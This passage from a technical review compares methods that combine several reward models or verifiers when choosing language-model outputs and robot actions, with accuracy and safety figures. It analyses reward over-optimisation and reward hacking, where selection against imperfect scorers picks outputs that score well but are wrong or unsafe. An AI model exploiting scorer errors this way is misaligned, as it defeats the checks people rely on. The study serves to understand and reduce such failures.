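| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

For the three weaker models, fitting the weights improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points over setting every weight to one. Fitting improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points over the best single rule, but not when Phi-3.5 generated the answers.

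Much of the improvement came from using Phi-3.5 to judge the weaker models' answers. When Gemma wrote the answers, the fitted weights were 33.9 for Phi-3.5, 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and almost zero for Gemma itself. But a single answer from Phi-3.5 was right 81.5% of the time, more often than any pool whose answers came from a weaker model, so a developer who can run Phi-3.5 would do better to have it write the answers.

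A weight of 33.9 on the average log-probability per token is less extreme than it sounds, because for a 100-token answer it is equivalent to a weight of 0.34 on the total log-probability. The averaging also means that the paper's guarantee doesn't cover the experiment, since subtracting s₁ cancels the base model's earlier influence only if s₁ is the total log-probability.

Wang and colleagues report that SLOP's accuracy tended to rise more steadily with n than best-of-n's did. This part of the result is the most relevant to over-optimisation, but averages over n cannot show where any decline began.

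### Why similar scorers add little

The same paper has a formula for how much an additional scorer is worth. Consider a choice between one right and one wrong answer. Each scorer's margin is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose the margins are normally distributed across questions, with mean 1 and variance σ², and any two scorers' margins have correlation η. The best pool of m scorers then gives the higher score to the right answer with probability

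Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

With σ² = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Four independent scorers raise this to Φ(2), or about 98%. If their correlation is 0.5, the four are equivalent to only 1.6 independent scorers, and accuracy falls to about 90%. Adding more scorers at that correlation cannot raise accuracy above 92%, the accuracy of two independent scorers.

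Yu and colleagues note that earlier research found combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. This may be because models trained on similar data share errors.

When scorers differ in quality, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the average margins and Σ is the margins' covariance matrix. Even a useful scorer can get a negative weight. Suppose two scorers have average margins of 1 and 0.3, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Adding their scores with equal weights gives 75% accuracy, worse than the 84% of the first scorer alone. Weights in the ratio 0.76 to −0.50 give 90%, because subtracting the weaker score removes much of the error they share. This could explain why the fitted weight for Gemma was −9.4 when Qwen2 wrote the answers.

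However, it can be hard to estimate the correlations accurately enough for this formula. Weights calculated from it, using the averages and covariances of scores on the calibration problems, gave accuracy close to that of the fitted weights for Qwen3 and Phi-3.5 and about 3 points lower for Qwen2. For Gemma, accuracy was only 43.4%, no better than picking a sample at random. Gemma's covariance matrix was so close to singular that small errors in the estimates could produce large errors in the weights.

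The formula also covers only two fixed answers. A large pool gives selection many more chances to find a response that every scorer overrates.

### Choosing blocks against the worst weights

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* addresses the case where the developer doesn't know the right weights. Its method, RMOD, treats the choice of each block as a game. One player chooses a probability distribution over possible next blocks, and the other chooses weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The first tries to raise, and the second to lower,

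λ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_G V_G) − KL divergence from the base model,

where V_g is the expected final reward on objective g, estimated by a prefix scorer.

When neither player can do better, all objectives with non-zero weight have the same expected reward, and the others have at least that much. A large λ puts most of the weight on the worst-performing objective, while a small λ spreads it more evenly.

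In practice, the software samples K blocks, adjusts the weights over several rounds and keeps the block with the highest weighted score. The printed rule for adjusting the weights multiplies each sampled block's contribution by its base probability. Likely blocks already appear more often in the sample, so this counts the base probability twice, and the result may not be the worst-case weights.

The main experiment steered Gemma 2 2B towards helpfulness and harmlessness, using scores from two GPT-2 reward models. It measured worst-case reward, the reward on whichever objective did worse. By this measure, 16-token blocks with K = 4 beat best-of-16. The next table shows how much this result depends on the basis of comparison. Blocks of 256 tokens cover a complete response.

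| Block length (tokens) | K | Reported KL bound (nats) | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2.87 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.43 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 | 27.73 | 1.27 |
| 256 | 4 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 16 | 3.02 | 0.80 |

Selecting among blocks does better than selecting among complete responses for the same number of candidates, but at a KL bound of about 3 nats, selecting among complete responses does better (0.80 compared with 0.68). The real advantage of complete responses at that bound may be larger, because the 3.02 nats reported for best-of-16 is above the usual bound of 1.84, perhaps because some full-length responses were counted as two blocks.

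These rewards cannot show over-optimisation, because the prefix scorers learned from the same two reward models that were used to measure the results. The comparison is evidence only of robustness to the mixing weights.

In a separate test, GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. The next table shows the percentage of responses whose lower rating of the two beat the base model's lower rating. The complete-response rules used the reward models directly, and the block rules used the prefix scorers.

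| Selection rule | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses, harmlessness only | 52.3 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Complete responses, helpfulness only | 54.9 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Complete responses, equal weights | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Complete responses, lower of the two rewards | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| 16-token blocks, equal weights | – | – | – | 57.6 |
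| 16-token blocks, RMOD | – | – | – | 59.1 |

The paper attributes the declines in the first and fourth rows to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward. This is plausible, but each decline is only about 1.6 points, and with 1,024 prompts the standard error of each figure is about as large.

At K = 16, choosing complete responses by the lower of their two rewards did 4.4 points worse than weighting the rewards equally and 5.9 points worse than using helpfulness alone. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score even if that score is the least reliable, so protecting against badly chosen weights can leave a system more exposed to errors in one scorer.

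RMOD did best overall, but its lead over equally weighted blocks could also be noise. With equal weights, selecting blocks and selecting complete responses gave almost the same win rate, although the block method's KL bound was 28 nats. Selecting blocks may have raised the reward far more than it improved quality.

In another experiment, with five objectives and UltraFeedback prompts, the researchers varied the block length from 4 to 128 tokens. Worst-case reward improved most with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens. They suggest that prefix scorers have trouble telling very short blocks apart, roughly as one would expect from the earlier noise calculation.

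### Using one score to correct another

Mixing weights can also counteract a known bias. When Mudgal and colleagues selected blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses became longer. They added a negative score for length, which kept responses close to their original length but lowered the win rate according to a separate judge, PaLM 2-L.

The win rate may be lower because the judge had favoured longer responses regardless of quality, in which case the correction removed a false gain. Alternatively, some of the extra length may have been useful. Comparing responses of equal length could help separate these explanations.

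The experiment used only blocks, with a FUDGE prefix scorer, so it doesn't show whether the same weights would work for tokens or complete responses.

### Safety and progress in robot control

The most detailed test of mixing weights with known scoring errors comes from robotics, where a simulator can supply the gold score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar and colleagues, who include all three developers of SLOP, study a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposes N short sequences of movements and a verifier simulates five control steps of each. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest

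0.5 × safety score + 0.5 × task score.

Despite the paper's title, this is closer to block selection than to choosing among complete responses, because an episode can contain 40 such decisions.

The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: a simulated arm that responded too weakly, one that responded too strongly, or random errors in the predicted positions of objects, typically about 10 cm along each axis. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 with an exact verifier increased safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and reduced the share of episodes with safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, the extra candidates still helped on average, raising safe completion to 47.0%, but most of the safety benefit disappeared, with violations falling only to 9.1%.

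Raising N made results worse on some tasks. When a robot had to place a frying pan using noisy positions, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the gold reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In the hardest group of human-safety tasks, with an arm simulated as too responsive, safe completion dropped from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. The predicted reward also fell in that group, so over-optimisation is a less certain explanation there. The researchers also picked out these cases after seeing the results.

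Unsafe movements can be selected for two reasons. The verifier may predict a violation, but the task score outweighs the safety penalty. A larger safety weight could prevent this. Or the verifier may miss the violation and give the movement a perfect safety score of zero. Changing the weights cannot alter the ranking among movements that all have a safety score of zero.

As N grew from 5 to 75, the number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 17 to 50 for the weak arm and from 16 to 42 for the strong arm. For position noise, the researchers reused saved decisions and considered only candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. The researchers excluded 268 decisions at N = 5 because no candidate looked safe, but none at N = 75, which may explain part of the increase.

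They then fitted the safety and task weights to gold rewards, as in SLOP. The table compares the original and fitted weights at N = 75, using soft selection in both cases.

| Verifier fault | Fitted weights (safety, task) | Safe completion (%) | Episodes with violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 0, 8.4 | 45.5, then 47.7 | 8.5, then 9.2 |
| Weak arm | 6.8, 5.4 | 54.2, then 48.8 | 3.2, then 5.1 |
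| Strong arm | 5.8, 12.1 | 52.3, then 53.9 | 5.4, then 4.4 |

Only the strong-arm case improved on both measures. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety zero weight, and violations rose slightly even though the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same tasks. For the two arm faults, they fitted the weights on three tasks. The gold reward they maximised also covered only the next five control steps, so it may have predicted the outcomes of whole episodes poorly.

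The comparison also changed the strength of selection. When the different scaling of the scores is taken into account, the multiplier on the task score nearly doubled for noisy positions and fell by about three-quarters for the weak arm. The weak arm's worse results may therefore be due to softer selection as much as to a different balance between safety and progress.

Changing the softness while keeping the original weights gave more consistent results. The parameter β sets the softness and works like λ in soft best-of-n. For the weak arm, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% under hard selection to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. For the strong arm, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvements were smaller for noisy positions, where β = 2 raised safe completion from 44.5% to 45.8% and cut violations from 9.8% to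 8.2%.

None of these differences reaches two standard errors if the 600 episodes per setting are treated as independent. No β was best on both safe completion and violations for every fault, so a developer would need to know which errors the verifier makes before choosing β.
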